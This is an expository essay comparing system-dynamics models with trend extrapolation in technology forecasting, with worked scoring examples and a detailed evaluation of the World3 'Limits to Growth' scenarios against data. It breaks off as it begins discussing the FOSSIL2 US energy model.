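# System-dynamics models and trend extrapolation in technology forecasting: their track records compared, and what they imply for models of AI progress

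## How feedback models and trend lines make forecasts, and how to score them

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will cost, how well it will perform or how widely people will use it at some later date. Most forecasters use one of two methods. In trend extrapolation, they use only past values of the quantity they are forecasting, such as the cost of solar panels or the number of aircraft ordered each year. They fit a line or curve to those values and extend it. With a structural model, they derive the forecast from assumed causes, such as investment, learning, depletion and delay, and from how those causes affect one another.

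System dynamics is one school of structural modelling. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the 1950s. In *Fons et origo*, Lane (2022) calls Forrester's 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics* the field's founding publication. Many well-known structural models come from outside system dynamics, including epidemiologists' models and energy economists' integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and the climate.

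Forecasters who know why a quantity is growing might be expected to predict technology better than those who only extend a trend line, because they should have a better idea of when the growth will stop. But there is also a respectable case for extrapolation. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, describes it as reliable, objective, cheap and quick, and says people use it for operational plans up to two years ahead and, in some fields such as population, for long-term forecasts.

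The best-known argument for modeling a system's structure instead of extrapolating trends appears in *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 Club of Rome book in which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at MIT presented a computer model of the world. They accepted that extrapolation works, especially for the very near future and for quantities that other trends do not much influence. But they wanted to look a century ahead, and their five quantities (population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution) all affect one another. The two camps therefore agree about short-term forecasts but disagree about long horizons and tightly connected systems.

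### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is an accumulated quantity, such as the water in a bathtub or the power stations now in service. A flow is the rate at which something adds to the stock or drains it. A stock can keep rising while its inflow falls, as long as the inflow exceeds the outflow, and people find this surprisingly hard to see. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) reports asking MIT graduate students to draw the water level in a tub from a graph of its inflow and outflow. Only 36 percent got it right, and many drew a level that copied the shape of the flow. With a similar graph of people entering and leaving a shop, 94 percent could read off when the most people came in or went out, but only 42 percent could work out when the shop was fullest. System dynamicists give errors like these as much of their reason for simulating on a computer instead of trusting intuition.

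Stocks and flows often form feedback loops, chains of causes that return to their start. A reinforcing loop amplifies the first change. For example, $100 in the bank at 7 percent earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, because the interest earns interest. A balancing loop counteracts the first change, as a thermostat does.

One equation is enough to show both loops at work:

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

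Here x is a stock, such as the number of units of a new machine in use, and dx/dt is the net flow into it. The term r · x is the reinforcing loop, since more machines in use bring more buyers. The term in brackets is the balancing loop, which is close to 1 while x is small and shrinks to zero as x approaches the ceiling K. With r at 0.1 per year, K at 100 and a starting value of 1, we can compare the result with pure exponential growth at the same rate, which has the reinforcing loop but no ceiling.

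| Year | Growth with a ceiling of 100 | Growth without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 20.1 |
| 40 | 35.5 | 54.6 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 148.4 |

After twenty years the two curves differ by about 6 percent. Ordinary measurement error could hide that difference, and so could a slightly different estimate of r, because exponential growth at 9.7 percent also reaches 6.9 at year 20. Thirty years later one value is two and a half times the other. A modeller also can't determine the ceiling, K, from the early data. Raising K from 100 to 200 moves the value at year 20 only from 6.9 to 7.2, but it moves the value at year 50 from 60 to 85. The modeller has to estimate K from other information, such as geology, physics or a count of possible customers, which forecasters of oil production found difficult.

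The same thing happens with real data. McGinnis (1973), in *Silly, yet important book*, a hostile review of *The Limits to Growth*, cites the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, who fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve (the S-shaped curve that the equation above produces) to United States census counts from 1800 to 1910. The two curves fitted about equally well but gave drastically different futures. McGinnis thought a social scientist should choose between them by assumptions about behaviour, for instance that people notice when they approach a limit and have fewer children. That is a structural argument, though it led McGinnis to a much less grim forecast than the book's.

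The small model has no delay. Suppose its balancing loop instead responds to the value of x ten years earlier, because firms finish the factories they have begun regardless of the market. When x reaches 100, the bracket still reflects the smaller stock of a decade before, so growth continues. With the same r and K, x climbs to about 127 a little after year 60 and then falls. A constant-growth line cannot reproduce this reversal, so a structural model might be expected to forecast better here. Größler, in *System Dynamics Projects That Failed to Make an Impact*, describes the airliner market as a balancing loop with two delays. New aircraft arrive 18 to 24 months after the order, and airlines are slow to recognise that they have too many seats.

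### Naive baselines and the skill score

A forecast can be close to the truth and still be worthless, if anybody could have come as close without the model. So the forecaster needs a naive baseline, a simple forecast that the model must beat. The simplest is no change: next year's value equals this year's. It is the right forecast for a series whose past movements carry no information about the direction of the next one, which *Simple forecasting models*, a set of course notes, calls a random walk without drift. A straight line is the next simplest, and there is more than one way to draw it. A forecaster can fit it to all the data, or use the random walk with drift, which starts from the latest value and adds the average past change for each step ahead. *Introduction to Forecasting* gives the formula for h steps beyond the nth observation:

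forecast = xₙ + h · (xₙ − x₁)/(n − 1)

The drift method extends the straight line through the first and last observations. A constant-growth forecast uses the average percentage change instead, which amounts to applying the drift method to the logarithms of the data.

The choice among these greatly affects the forecast. In the small model, x grows from 1 to 6.9 by year 20. From that history, the forecast for year 50 is 6.9 with no change, 15.9 with the drift line and 127 with constant growth. The true value is 60. An instruction to "continue the trend" therefore has to specify the curve. McGinnis unintentionally provided another example. *The Limits to Growth* printed a curve of carbon dioxide in the air, drawn from measurements taken between 1958 and 1970, that reached about 378 parts per million in 2000. McGinnis refitted the data by least squares, got 344, and criticized the book for the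 difference. The concentration measured at Mauna Loa in 2000 was about 370.

Meteorologists have the most practice at scoring forecasts against baselines. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually an unskilled one such as chance or persistence (the weather forecaster's word for no change). Murphy (1988), in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error and Their Relationships*, worked with scores built on the mean squared error, MSE, which is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. The general form is

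skill score = 1 − MSE of the model / MSE of the baseline

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that ties with the baseline scores 0. The documentation of climpred, a software package for checking climate forecasts, lists the minimum score as minus infinity.

A sensible model can score below zero if its ceiling is wrong. For example, a modeller at year 20 has the right equation, the right r and the correct current value, but puts the ceiling at 40 when it is really 100. A rival who knows nothing about ceilings assumes the average growth rate of the first twenty years will continue.

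| Year | Outcome | Feedback model, ceiling of 40 | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| 35 | 25.1 | 19.4 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 32.3 | 127.1 |

Over years 25, 30 and 35 the model's mean squared error is 12.7 and the baseline's is 7.9, which gives a skill score of 1 − 12.7/7.9, or about −0.6. The model represents the system's causes better than the baseline does, but it forecasts these years worse because the value it assigns to one of those causes is wrong. At year 50 the model is too low by 28 and the baseline is too high by 67, for a skill score of 0.83. An evaluator who stopped in year 35 would have rejected the more accurate forecast for year 50. Any verdict on a structural model therefore has to specify the forecast horizon, and a test period that ends before the trend turns can only show the error that the added structure introduces.

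A score also needs a named baseline. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* notes that persistence (forecasting no change) is sometimes a more accurate reference than the long-run average and sometimes less, and that a weighted mix of the two beats either. Its author complains that this had surprisingly little effect on how meteorologists choose baselines. In technology forecasting, the usual problem is a baseline that is too weak. When a quantity grows every year, any model that predicts growth will beat a forecast of no change, so constant growth is normally a fairer baseline.

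### Forecasts, hindcasts and fits

A true forecast is recorded before the outcome. In a hindcast, the analyst gives a method data only up to some past date and compares its forecasts with what followed. *Simple forecasting models* gives the standard procedure, which is to estimate the model on the first 80 of 100 observations and test it on the last 20. A fit is a weaker test than either, because the modeller has seen all the data and may have adjusted the parameters until the output matched, which is called calibration.

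A model's fit to past data does not show how well it forecasts. When critics objected that the equations in the world model rested largely on opinion, Dennis Meadows answered that the numbers were good because the model matched the actual trends from 1900 to 1970, according to Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976). McGinnis had already pointed out that the model should match those trends, since the team had fitted the curves to the same years.

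System dynamicists knew that they had a problem here. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, complained that colleagues typically printed a simulated curve beside the real one and left the reader to judge whether they were close enough. Sterman called historical fit a weak test but a necessary one, and proposed reporting the typical percentage error together with a breakdown of the mean squared error that goes back to the econometrician Henri Theil:

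MSE = (S̄ − Ā)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − ρ) · s_S · s_A

S is the simulated series and A is the actual one. The bars mark averages, each s is a standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between the two series. The first term measures bias, where the model runs too high or too low throughout. The second measures unequal variation, where the simulated trend or swings are too large or too small. The last term measures unequal covariation, the point-by-point mismatch that can remain even when the two series have the same average and spread.

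Sterman tried this on a large system dynamics model of the American economy and its energy supply, starting the simulation in 1950 and comparing about thirty years of output with the historical record. Simulated private investment had a typical error of 11.7 percent, but nearly 90 percent of the squared error was unequal covariation. The model got the trend about right but deliberately left out the business cycle, which made actual investment swing around that trend. The model did worse on the real price of energy, with a typical error of 14 percent. Bias made up 58 percent of the squared error, because the actual price fell by over 30 percent between 1950 and 1970 and the model missed part of the fall. Sterman could have tuned the model to reproduce the fall but chose not to, arguing that ad hoc adjustment would not increase confidence in the model's structure.

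The breakdown is useful for finding out what is wrong with a model, but it has two gaps as a measure of forecasting ability. First, it doesn't compare the model with a baseline. Simulated real GNP stayed within 5 percent of the record, but American output grew fairly steadily over those decades, so a constant-growth line would probably have passed too. Second, it gives too little weight to errors in timing. Sterman points out that a cycle of the right size, shifted by a constant interval, shows up as unequal covariation, which the method tends to treat as noise. Größler reports that nearly 92 percent of the error in a model of aircraft orders was of this kind and attributes it to noise in the data. That may be correct, but an aircraft maker deciding whether to build another assembly line needs to know the year of the peak.

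Sterman's claim that the thirty years amount to a forecast after the fact has some merit, because the parameters came mostly from engineering data, management data and other people's econometric estimates, and no statistical procedure was used to minimise the error. But the model was built after the 1973 oil shock, and whoever chose its structure knew what had happened, so the exercise falls somewhere between a hindcast and a fit.

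### Scenarios and warnings

An unconditional forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario is a claim about what will happen if certain inputs take certain values. Sterman's energy model was given population, technical progress and, up to 1982, the actual oil price set by the exporters' cartel OPEC. Even a perfect match would therefore have shown only that the model produces correct energy use when given correct oil prices, which nobody had in 1970. An evaluator can score such a model with the true inputs, which tests its account of causes, or with the inputs its builders expected at the time, which tests it as a forecast. Either method is legitimate if the evaluator reports which inputs were used. It is not legitimate to publish a dozen scenarios and afterwards point to the one closest to the outcome.

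Many system dynamicists would object to having their models scored as forecasts, because in their view the models exist to explain behaviour and compare policies. *The Limits to Growth* compares its aim to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will slow, turn and fall, but not how high it will go. It says that forecasting the world's population in 1993 to within a few percent would take a far more complicated model. There is also a technical argument, which Sterman credits to Forrester. Random shocks push any oscillating system off its path, so even a perfect model cannot forecast exact values of a social system further ahead than about a quarter of its natural period. That is about two years for a cycle of eight to ten years, the length Größler gives for the airline market. Featherston and Doolan, in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*, add Karl Popper's distinction between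 prophecy and scientific prediction, which holds only as long as its assumptions do.

Researchers in the field disagree about this. Lyneis (1998), in *System Dynamics In Business Forecasting*, argues that managers will base decisions on some assumption about the future whatever modellers think of forecasting, and that calibrated system dynamics models can forecast the short to middle term more reliably than statistical models. *Pushing the Limits*, which describes a price model built for a petrochemical company, makes a similar case for forecasting commodity prices over the short term.

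The disclaimers limit what one can fairly score. It would be wrong to mark the 1972 team down for a 1993 population figure that they had said they could not supply. But their first conclusion was that, if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "within the next one hundred years", and that the most probable result was a sudden decline in population and industrial capacity. That conclusion includes a condition, a deadline, a direction and a judgement of probability, and they published it to influence decisions. McGinnis concluded that the world model was a projection model and "deserves to be evaluated as such". The review is right on this point, although it is unreliable on the mechanics, since it treats population and capital as curves imposed from outside when the book derives them from births, deaths, investment and wear. A claim that growth will turn into decline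 before a given date is a forecast of a turning point. One can check whether the condition held, whether the turn came, and whether the quantities were moving along the projected path in the meantime.

### Which forecasts are left to score

World models, energy demand, oil and gas, solar costs, aircraft orders and epidemics are usable test cases because people published forecasts, enough time has passed to check at least part of them, and a simpler method was available for comparison. These cases are far from a random sample. Some of the models became famous because they alarmed people or because they failed, which may make structural forecasting look worse than it is.

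The published record of commercial models is probably biased toward successes. Lyneis's 1998 paper presents an accurate forecast from an aircraft model built by Pugh-Roberts Associates, the consultancy where he was a senior vice president. He concedes in the paper that not all forecasts turn out as accurate. Lyneis and Glucksman (1989) mention in *Market Analysis and Forecasting as a Strategic Business Tool* that the firm had developed a number of models to forecast demand in particular markets. Without the results of the other models, one good forecast of an aircraft cycle shows that accurate forecasts are possible, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. Featherston and Doolan observe that poor applications of system dynamics are hard to find in print, partly because journals reject them. Größler's paper is a rare account of disappointment, and even there the problem was that an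 airline ignored a model Größler considered sound.

Trend extrapolation has the same problem in a less visible form. People remember and name the trends that held for decades. Hardly anyone writes a paper about a growth rate projected in a planning memo that stopped holding two years later, so a collection of celebrated trends will overstate how well extrapolation works. In the safest comparisons, an analyst fixed the rules first and then applied both methods to every series in a set. Few such comparisons exist for technology.

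## World3 against fifty years of data

The most famous system dynamics forecasts concern the whole world, and they are now old enough to check in part. Jay Forrester sketched the first world model, World2, on the flight home from a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, a loosely organised group of people worried about long-term global problems, and published it in 1971. His former student Dennis Meadows then led the team that built a larger model, World3. *The Limits to Growth* reported its results. The team revised World3 slightly for sequels in 1992 and 2004, and researchers who compare it with data have not all used the same version.

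### How World3 grows and collapses

World3 divides the world into population, industrial capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and pollution. A columnist who translated the program line by line counted about 150 equations (*Computation and the Human Predicament*, American Scientist, 2012). Twelve track stocks and 21 track flows. These are mostly bookkeeping, since population, for instance, can change only through births and deaths. The other equations describe how parts of the model influence each other, and the modellers had to choose more than 400 constants, starting values and table entries. Life expectancy, for example, depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. The modellers multiplied these four effects and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. Adding the effects instead might have changed the results dramatically.

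*Recalibration of limits to growth*, by Nebel, Kling and colleagues, describes two reinforcing loops that drive growth in World3. A larger population has more births after a delay of 15 to 30 years. More investment builds more industrial capital, whose output funds further investment. Other parts of the model, such as the fixed area of land that farmers could cultivate, limit this growth.

In the book's "standard run", which later researchers call "business as usual" or BAU, society continues to behave as it did between 1900 and 1970. Growth ends because extracting resources takes a growing share of industrial capital. According to *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008), this share stays at 5 percent until nearly half of the original resources are gone, then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter are left. Capital used in mines and wells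 cannot produce fertiliser, farm machinery or new factories. Once investment falls below the rate at which existing factories wear out, industrial capital shrinks, which reduces output and leaves even less to invest. Food production falls along with industrial output, and the death rate rises.

Stopping population growth does not prevent the collapse. In one run in the Club of Rome book, births equal deaths from 1975 onwards, but the capital loop alone still uses up the resources, and industry collapses. Doubling the resources doesn't prevent it either, because industry then grows for longer and pollutes more. Pollution builds up with a delay, cuts harvests and shortens lives. Its effect is strongly nonlinear. In Turner's account, pollution at two or three times its 1970 level does almost no harm, but at forty times that level it cuts life expectancy by 10 percent, and the damage accelerates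 from there.

According to the team's 1974 technical report, industrial output and food per person both peak around 2015 in the standard run, and population peaks at about seven billion around 2030.

### The early critics

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, attacked World2 in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurements without Data". He objected that Forrester had taken none of the model's relationships from data or empirical studies. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the world models, recounts the dispute in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus had plotted birth rates against national income for several countries, next to a curve he presented as Forrester's assumption. Forrester replied in 1974 that the curve came from one equation with food, crowding and pollution held constant, whereas all three varied in the real data.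 When he ran the complete model, the result roughly resembled the data.

Forrester was right about the chart, but part of the complaint still holds, because the modellers used historical data to set many of World3's constants but did not estimate its equations statistically. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) made this milder objection, accepting that the team had made some attempt to calibrate equations such as those for population. Bardi reads the change as a retreat. Even the milder objection is a problem for anyone who wants to use World3 as a forecast, because the model's curves have no error bars if its constants have no error estimates. In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus also credited the MIT team with building the first global model, and with trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

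The more important dispute was about technology. A group at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom* in 1973, a critique longer than the book it criticised. Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, summarises two of its charges. The Sussex group thought that World3 gave people too little credit for solving environmental problems by invention, and they judged the model inadequate by the standards of linear modelling. Sterman later answered that those are the wrong standards for a model full of nonlinear feedback, which seems fair. The charge about invention is harder to dismiss, and Nordhaus's 1992 paper shows how much depends on it. In his simple growth model, income per person keeps rising as long as

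h > (1 − ω − δ) · n + λ · μ

Here h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth, and μ is the fraction of the remaining resources that the world uses each year. The shares of output due to labour, capital and resources are ω, δ and λ, which Nordhaus set at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. He assumed that population grows by 1 percent a year and that the world uses 0.5 percent of its remaining resources each year. The threshold for h is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent a year. A small increase in h across this threshold changes the path of living standards from permanent decline to permanent growth. Productivity in rich countries had historically grown by 1 to 2 percent a year.

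This result itself depends on the assumption that labour and capital can always replace scarce resources. If some resource is essential and has no substitute, general progress may not be enough. Nordhaus accepted this and concluded that theory alone could not settle the debate. He also noted that World3 left out ongoing technological change and any substitution of abundant inputs for scarce ones such as land.

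The World3 team replied that even scenarios with generous assumptions about technology ended in decline. In 1972 that reply was weak. Turner lists the assumptions of the book's "comprehensive technology" scenario: practically unlimited resources, recycling of 75 percent of materials, pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter of its 1970 level, and a doubling of crop yields. Most of these are one-time improvements, which steady growth eventually overtakes. The 2004 version of the model is a better answer. Herrington says that its technology scenario assumes progress of 4 percent a year, and that output still declines eventually because the technologies become so expensive that they draw capital away from other uses.

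Other critics found that small changes in World3's parameters could alter its path considerably. *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), the master's thesis behind Herrington's paper, written under the surname Branderhorst, calls this criticism valid but not fatal. Turner had repeated the critics' runs in 2013 and confirmed the sensitivity, but overshoot and collapse still followed in each case. The defence, then, is that the shape of the path is robust even if the dates are not. That is reasonable for a model meant to explain behaviour, but a forecast that growth will end is much less useful when the date shifts easily with the inputs. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated how well such a model could guide policy.

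The standard run shows industry and population still growing in 2000, so the common claim that the book predicted collapse by then is wrong. Turner traced the claim to a 1972 review in the New York Times and found it repeated in textbooks and a United Nations report.

### Three comparisons, three answers

Turner compared three scenarios from the original book with data for 1970 to 2000, which the modellers could not have used for calibration. Besides the standard run and comprehensive technology, he tested "stabilized world", in which people also choose smaller families and less material consumption. For each quantity, he calculated the errors in the scenario's value in 2000 and in its rate of change. He considered errors of up to 20 percent in the value and 50 percent in the rate of change acceptable.

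The standard run did well on this test. In 2000 its population matched the data, food per person was 5 percent too low, industrial output per person was 5 percent too high, and pollution was 15 percent too high. The comprehensive technology scenario had twice the real amount of food per person, and the stabilized world scenario had a population 25 percent too small. The standard run's population matched the data because two errors cancelled: its birth rate was 15 percent too high and its death rate was 40 percent too high. Turner repeated the comparison in 2012 and 2014 with newer data, and the standard run again fitted best.

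Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, running to between 2015 and 2020 depending on the series. One scenario, BAU2, is business as usual (BAU) with doubled resources. Herrington counted how often each scenario was closest to the data, with ties counting for every scenario involved. Comprehensive technology was closest 7 times, BAU2 6 times, BAU 4 times and stabilized world 3 times, while two variables were inconclusive. Branderhorst's thesis had wrongly predicted that BAU would fit best. The four scenarios had fairly similar values for nearly every variable except pollution, so the ranking often depended on the rate of change over the last five years. Herrington warned that new data could alter the ranking.

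Herrington was too generous to World3 in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) when claiming to know of no other model that had "forecast this accurately several decades into the future". The World3 team had recalibrated the model to data up to about 1990 for the first sequel, and Herrington scaled several real-world series to match the model in that year. Herrington's comparison with real-world data therefore tests roughly 25 years of forecasting, some of which had already passed when the 2004 version came out.

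Nebel and colleagues (2023) tried to improve World3's fit to the data. They selected 35 parameters and had a computer vary each one, initially between 50 and 150 percent of its default value. The program kept the single change that most reduced the total error, then repeated the process. They measured error by the normalized root mean square deviation (NRMSD), the typical gap between model and data divided by the average of the data. Where the model's units had no real-world equivalent, they compared yearly growth rates instead of levels. The data covered the last fifty years, except for services, which had only thirty.

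| Series | Real-world measure | Compared by | BAU | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Number of people | Level | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | Index of industrial production | Growth | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | Kilocalories per day | Growth | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | Growth | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Nonrenewable resources | Fossil fuel consumption | Growth | 0.703 | 0.757 |
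| Services per person | Education index | Growth | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | Human Development Index | Level | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | Published footprint accounts | Level | 0.462 | 0.343 |

The total error, a weighted average in which population counts most, fell 18 percent, from 0.3318 to 0.2719, which seems a modest improvement for a search over 35 parameters. The fit became worse for food, resources and human welfare, and the error for welfare doubled.

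Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe. The search produced a labour force participation rate of 102 percent, which is impossible. It also cut the time needed to develop urban and industrial land from ten years to about six months, and lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. The largest change the paper reports is in the average lifetime of industrial capital, from 2 years to 15, but the original model used 14 years, so the "2" is probably a slip and the real change small. If a search reaches impossible values to reduce its error, it is probably compensating for a fault in the equations or the proxies.

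Nebel and colleagues placed the data somewhere between BAU and BAU2, with BAU fitting slightly better (a total error of 0.3318, against 0.3474 for BAU2). Turner's best fit was the original standard run, and Herrington's was a tie between BAU2 and comprehensive technology. The model version explains part of the difference between Turner and the others, but not the difference between Herrington and Nebel, who both used the 2004 version. Their results differ even for industrial output, which both measured with the index of industrial production. Herrington divided the index by population, added a second measure based on investment, and looked at recent changes, which favoured BAU2. Nebel and colleagues smoothed fifty years of growth rates and found that BAU2's error was almost twice BAU's. Reasonable choices of this kind reverse the ranking, so the data are not enough to determine which scenario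 fits best.

### World3 against constant growth

All three studies compared World3 only with other runs of World3, and none reports how a naive baseline would have scored. Part of this gap can be filled.

For series compared by growth rate, the arithmetic is short. Suppose that actual growth averages m percent a year and varies around that average with a standard deviation of s. A forecaster who predicts the same growth rate g every year gets

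NRMSD = √((g − m)² + s²) / m

If the forecast gets the average growth rate right, g equals m and the score is s/m, the spread of growth rates divided by their mean. A forecast of no growth cannot score below 1. BAU scored 1.06 on food per person, so its typical error was slightly larger than the growth it was supposed to predict.

A forecaster in 1972 did not know how fast industrial production would grow on average in the following decades. *The Limits to Growth* reported that world industrial production had grown by 7 percent a year between 1963 and 1968. A table in its first chapter gives a doubling time of ten years at that rate. Growth since 1970 has been much slower whichever index is used. It has averaged roughly 3 percent a year, with the exact figure depending on the index.

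| Average growth after 1970 | Lowest possible score for a 7 percent forecast | Spread at which the true average would tie with BAU |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 1.80 | 2.0 points |
| 3.0 percent | 1.33 | 2.4 points |
| 3.5 percent | 1.00 | 2.8 points |

BAU's score of 0.81 is better than the 7 percent forecast's in every row. A forecaster who knew the true average growth rate in advance would have scored better than BAU if growth rates varied by less than the amount in the last column. World industrial output shrank in the recessions of 1975, 2009 and 2020, so growth rates in the raw data probably varied by more than that. Nebel and colleagues smoothed their data, which reduces the variation, so on the smoothed data the two scores would probably be close.

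Energy gives a similar result. Heinberg (2022) reports in *MuseLetter #348* that world energy production grew by 5.4 percent a year from 1960 to 1972 and by only about 2 percent a year since. Extending the earlier rate would give a score of at least (5.4 − 2)/2 = 1.7. BAU scored 0.70 on fossil fuel consumption, a closely related series.

These scores come from the 2004 version, whose builders had seen some of the slowdown. But the original version also beat the obvious extrapolation of its day. Industrial output per person grew by 5 percent a year from 1963 to 1968. If that had continued, output per person would have more than quadrupled between 1970 and 2000, but it grew far less. The 1972 standard run was within 5 percent of the data in 2000.

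Extrapolating from a longer period would have worked better. Nordhaus cites Angus Maddison's estimate that output per person has grown by 1.6 percent a year since 1820. At that rate it rises by about 60 percent in thirty years, which is much closer to what happened to industry. World3 may have had an advantage for a similar reason, since its builders calibrated it on the seventy years from 1900, including two world wars and the Depression, rather than on the 1960s boom alone.

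For population, unlike the other variables, Nebel and colleagues compared levels. The scores below use United Nations estimates for every tenth year from 1970 to 2020, so they are only roughly comparable with the published score for BAU, which uses every year. The actual population was 6.15 billion in 2000 and 7.84 billion in 2020.

| Forecast starting in 1970 | Billions in 2000 | Billions in 2020 | NRMSD |
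|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth at the 1970 rate, 2.1 percent | 6.89 | 10.45 | 0.22 |
| Straight line, average yearly increase of 1950–1970 | 5.49 | 6.69 | 0.12 |
| Straight line, yearly increase of 1970 | 6.02 | 7.58 | 0.025 |
| Constant growth at the true 1970–2020 average, 1.5 percent | 5.80 | 7.84 | 0.04 |

The first three forecasts use only information that people had in 1972, while the fourth needs hindsight. BAU's score of 0.021 is ten times better than that of constant growth at the 1970 rate. It also beats constant growth with the correct average and is about level with a straight line that adds 78 million people every year. Nobody in 1972 had a strong reason to choose that line over the other two, so it would be unfair to say World3 failed to beat a naive forecast. Still, a straight line could have matched the fit that looks most striking in these studies.

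### Why the growth years cannot test the collapse

World3's success up to 2000 supports the parts of the model that produce growth, but is little evidence for the parts that end it, depletion and pollution, because neither had yet had much effect in the model. Turner estimated that 76 to 91 percent of fossil fuels were still in the ground in 2000, depending on the size of the original stock. The model does not raise the cost of extraction until that share falls to nearly 50 percent. Extending his more pessimistic estimate, Turner expected a noticeable rise in the cost around 2030. Pollution, measured by the rise in carbon dioxide since 1900, was 2.7 times its 1970 level, far below the level at which it does serious damage in the model.

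Turner argued that the good fit supports the model as a whole, because World3's sectors affect one another and a serious flaw in one should cause visible errors in the others. This argument would be strong if all the loops had been active, but some were not. Even in the active loops, large errors in both the birth and death rates did not affect the population total.

Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios, BAU2 and comprehensive technology, hardly differ before 2020, although BAU2 ends in a collapse and comprehensive technology in a moderate decline. However well both fit, we cannot use data from before 2020 to judge which outcome is more likely. The poor fit of the stabilized world scenario is more informative, but mainly about people's choices. It shows that the world did not adopt that scenario's policies, which we could have learned without a model.

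Nebel and colleagues met the same limit when they repeated their search from different starting points. The size of the resource stock they arrived at depended on the starting point, while the total error varied little. Starting with doubled resources led to a stock between those of BAU and BAU2, and to a slightly lower error than starting with BAU's own figure. Like the ceiling K in the earlier small growth model, the resource stock largely determines when growth ends, and fifty years of data are not enough to establish its size.

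### The peaks so far

The world models predicted several turning points whose dates have now passed, the earliest in Forrester's World2. MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020) quotes Nordhaus's 1973 complaint that Forrester predicted a peak in the world's material standard of living in 1990, followed by decline. World output per person has since risen by more than half. Nordhaus later reported that in the baseline of the 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth*, food per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40 percent over three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and then falls by about 4 percent a year, which would have left it a third below the peak by 2020. Neither decline happened. Herrington defends the books by saying that the reversals in all their scenario graphs come after 2000, which is hard to reconcile with a food peak in 1994.

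Herrington's rate-of-change errors provide another test, which the paper does not draw out. Each error is the scenario's change minus the real change, divided by the real change. For food per person, BAU's error was −342 percent, so food supply was already falling in the scenario about 2.4 times as fast as it was slowly rising in reality. Food was falling in the other three scenarios as well, including the two that fitted best overall. For industrial output per person, BAU's errors were −107 and −90 percent on the two measures, so output in the scenario had practically stopped growing while real output continued to rise. The scenario's values were still close to the real ones because the curves had only begun to separate. But the direction of change matters most for a turning point, and the model got it wrong for food and had industrial output levelling off too early.

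The 1974 report's projected 2015 peak for industrial output and food per person has also passed without a lasting fall in either. Its projected population peak of seven billion was too low. The world's population passed seven billion in 2011 and eight billion in 2022, and is still growing.

In the recalibrated model, industrial output peaks in about 2023, food production peaks a few years later than in BAU, and depletion causes a general collapse that starts between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues saw some early signs of this in the data. The Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, began to fall after 2019. The world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, and the education index fell in 2021. Growth in industrial production had slowed, although they could not yet see a turning point.

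The obvious explanation for most of these signs is the Covid-19 pandemic, which the paper lists among the short-term events that World3 cannot reproduce. Later figures support that explanation. By 2023 the Human Development Index was above its 2019 value and life expectancy had recovered. World industrial production passed its 2019 level in 2021 and was still growing in 2024. The Club of Rome reported in September 2026 that greenhouse gas emissions had grown by another 380 million tonnes in 2025, which would be unlikely if industry were collapsing.

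The recalibrated forecast has not failed yet, because 2030 is still four years away. It will be difficult to score even then. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable, and that the model's equations hold only while the curves are rising, because people would rearrange their economies once a collapse began.

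## US energy demand: forecasts made in the 1970s and after

Forecasts of US energy use are a cleaner test of the two methods than World3. Statisticians measure energy use in a single unit, the quad (a quadrillion British thermal units, or Btu), and in 1979 researchers ran a system dynamics model and four other structural models on largely the same assumptions. All five produced figures for 2000, which we can compare with the outcome and with simple trend lines. The United States used about 80 quads in 1978.

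### FOSSIL2

Roger Naill, the main developer of the system dynamics model FOSSIL2, had worked on World3 and modeled natural gas depletion before turning to the whole American energy system. In 1977 a House subcommittee asked his group at Dartmouth College to evaluate President Carter's first National Energy Plan, and the group used an earlier version, FOSSIL1, to do it. The new Department of Energy soon hired Naill. According to Naill and Belanger's *A System Dynamics Model for National Energy Policy Planning*, the department used FOSSIL2 for the projections in every later plan, starting in 1979. Speed helped the model gain adoption. In *A History of Making Energy Policy*, an insiders' account, Backus and Amlin recall that FOSSIL1 ran in 12 seconds, while the government's existing model took 100 hours.

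Depletion is the central mechanism. Producers use the cheapest oil and gas first, so costs and prices rise as the remaining stock shrinks. Higher prices then act through three balancing loops:

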